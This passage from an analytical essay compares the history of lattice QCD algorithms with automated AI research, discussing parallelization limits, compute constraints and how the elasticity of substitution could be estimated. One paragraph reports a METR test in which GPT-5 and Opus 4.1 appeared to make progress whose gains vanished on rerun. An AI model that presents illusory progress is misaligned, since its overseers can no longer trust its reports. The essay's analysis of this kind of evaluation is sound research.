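Some limits would remain even with unlimited labour and many more chips. In lattice QCD, the trajectories of a hybrid Monte Carlo chain have to run one after another. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI research has similar limits. Training runs contain computations that depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results.

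Trammell's model compares how fast the number of researchers grows with how fast they get better at working in parallel. If their ability to work in parallel improves at least as fast as their number grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion comes later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers could share code and start with identical knowledge, so Trammell thinks they might coordinate much better than people, at least at first.

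The sign problem is a different kind of obstacle because the computation required grows exponentially, and more efficient programs achieve little unless they remove that growth. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, such a barrier would mean that capability responds very weakly to better algorithms, which would stop the loop even if labour could fully replace compute. AI training does not look like this so far. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted are power laws, which makes them more like the Berlin Wall than the sign problem.

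### Where the comparison breaks down

Lattice physicists work with a fixed theory, so a new version of hybrid Monte Carlo should give the same averages as the old one. They can use a small grid to check that a method is correct, and need large grids mainly to find out how fast it is. A new training method, by contrast, changes the resulting AI system, so researchers also have to test whether it still works in a large model. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

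Lattice QCD also has a fixed target. The up and down quarks have definite masses, and once a simulation reaches them it does not need lighter ones. AI companies, by contrast, keep trying to build more capable systems, and as their largest training runs grow, so do near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model may therefore describe AI research better than their first, even though its data are worse. If hardware were fixed, however, the largest possible training run would stop growing too.

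AI research also has weaker measures of success. Physicists can compare calculated hadron masses with measured ones, yet they took nearly twenty years to detect the error from quenching. AI researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, and companies can train a model to do well on these without improving it as much elsewhere. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran the final programs again. The more often automated researchers mistake noise for progress, the more compute they need for checking.

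These three differences suggest that compute limits AI research more tightly than it limited work on lattice algorithms. Another difference favours acceleration. A better training method can produce AI systems that are better at finding training methods, whereas a faster solver gives physicists more results without making them better at inventing the next solver. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the response of research effort to capability was close to zero in lattice QCD until AI research produced coding agents such as LQCDMaster. The lattice record can therefore help estimate the return to research, but not the response of effort to capability, for which Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence.

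### Why one field's history cannot give an elasticity

Measuring σ requires changing labour while holding compute fixed, or the reverse, and seeing how much progress changes. In lattice QCD, computers became more powerful, the research community grew and ideas improved at the same time, with no comparison group. If labour and compute both grow tenfold, the production function gives ten times the effort whatever σ is, so σ can't be estimated from a history of that kind.

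Unequal growth in compute and labour does not solve the problem. Suppose compute rises 1,000-fold and labour doubles. With equal weights, effort rises about 4-fold if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 and about 270-fold if σ is 2. A 270-fold increase in the rate of progress could therefore mean that compute replaced labour very effectively, or that σ is 0.5 and better ideas made each unit of effort about 70 times more productive. Separating the two explanations requires an independent measure of how much the ideas contributed, which lattice physicists do not have. In 2000, *Lattice Field Theory* reported that lattice physicists did not understand the scaling of their algorithms well enough to predict how much computing they would need.

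Experiments would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though less so with AI agents in place of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

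The same kind of experiment could work in lattice QCD. Groups with different numbers of agents and different computing budgets could try to speed up the same solver, and each new version would have to reproduce a known answer. This would give an elasticity for solver development. Because solver tests need little compute and the answer is known in advance, that elasticity would probably understate how much compute limits research on large AI models.
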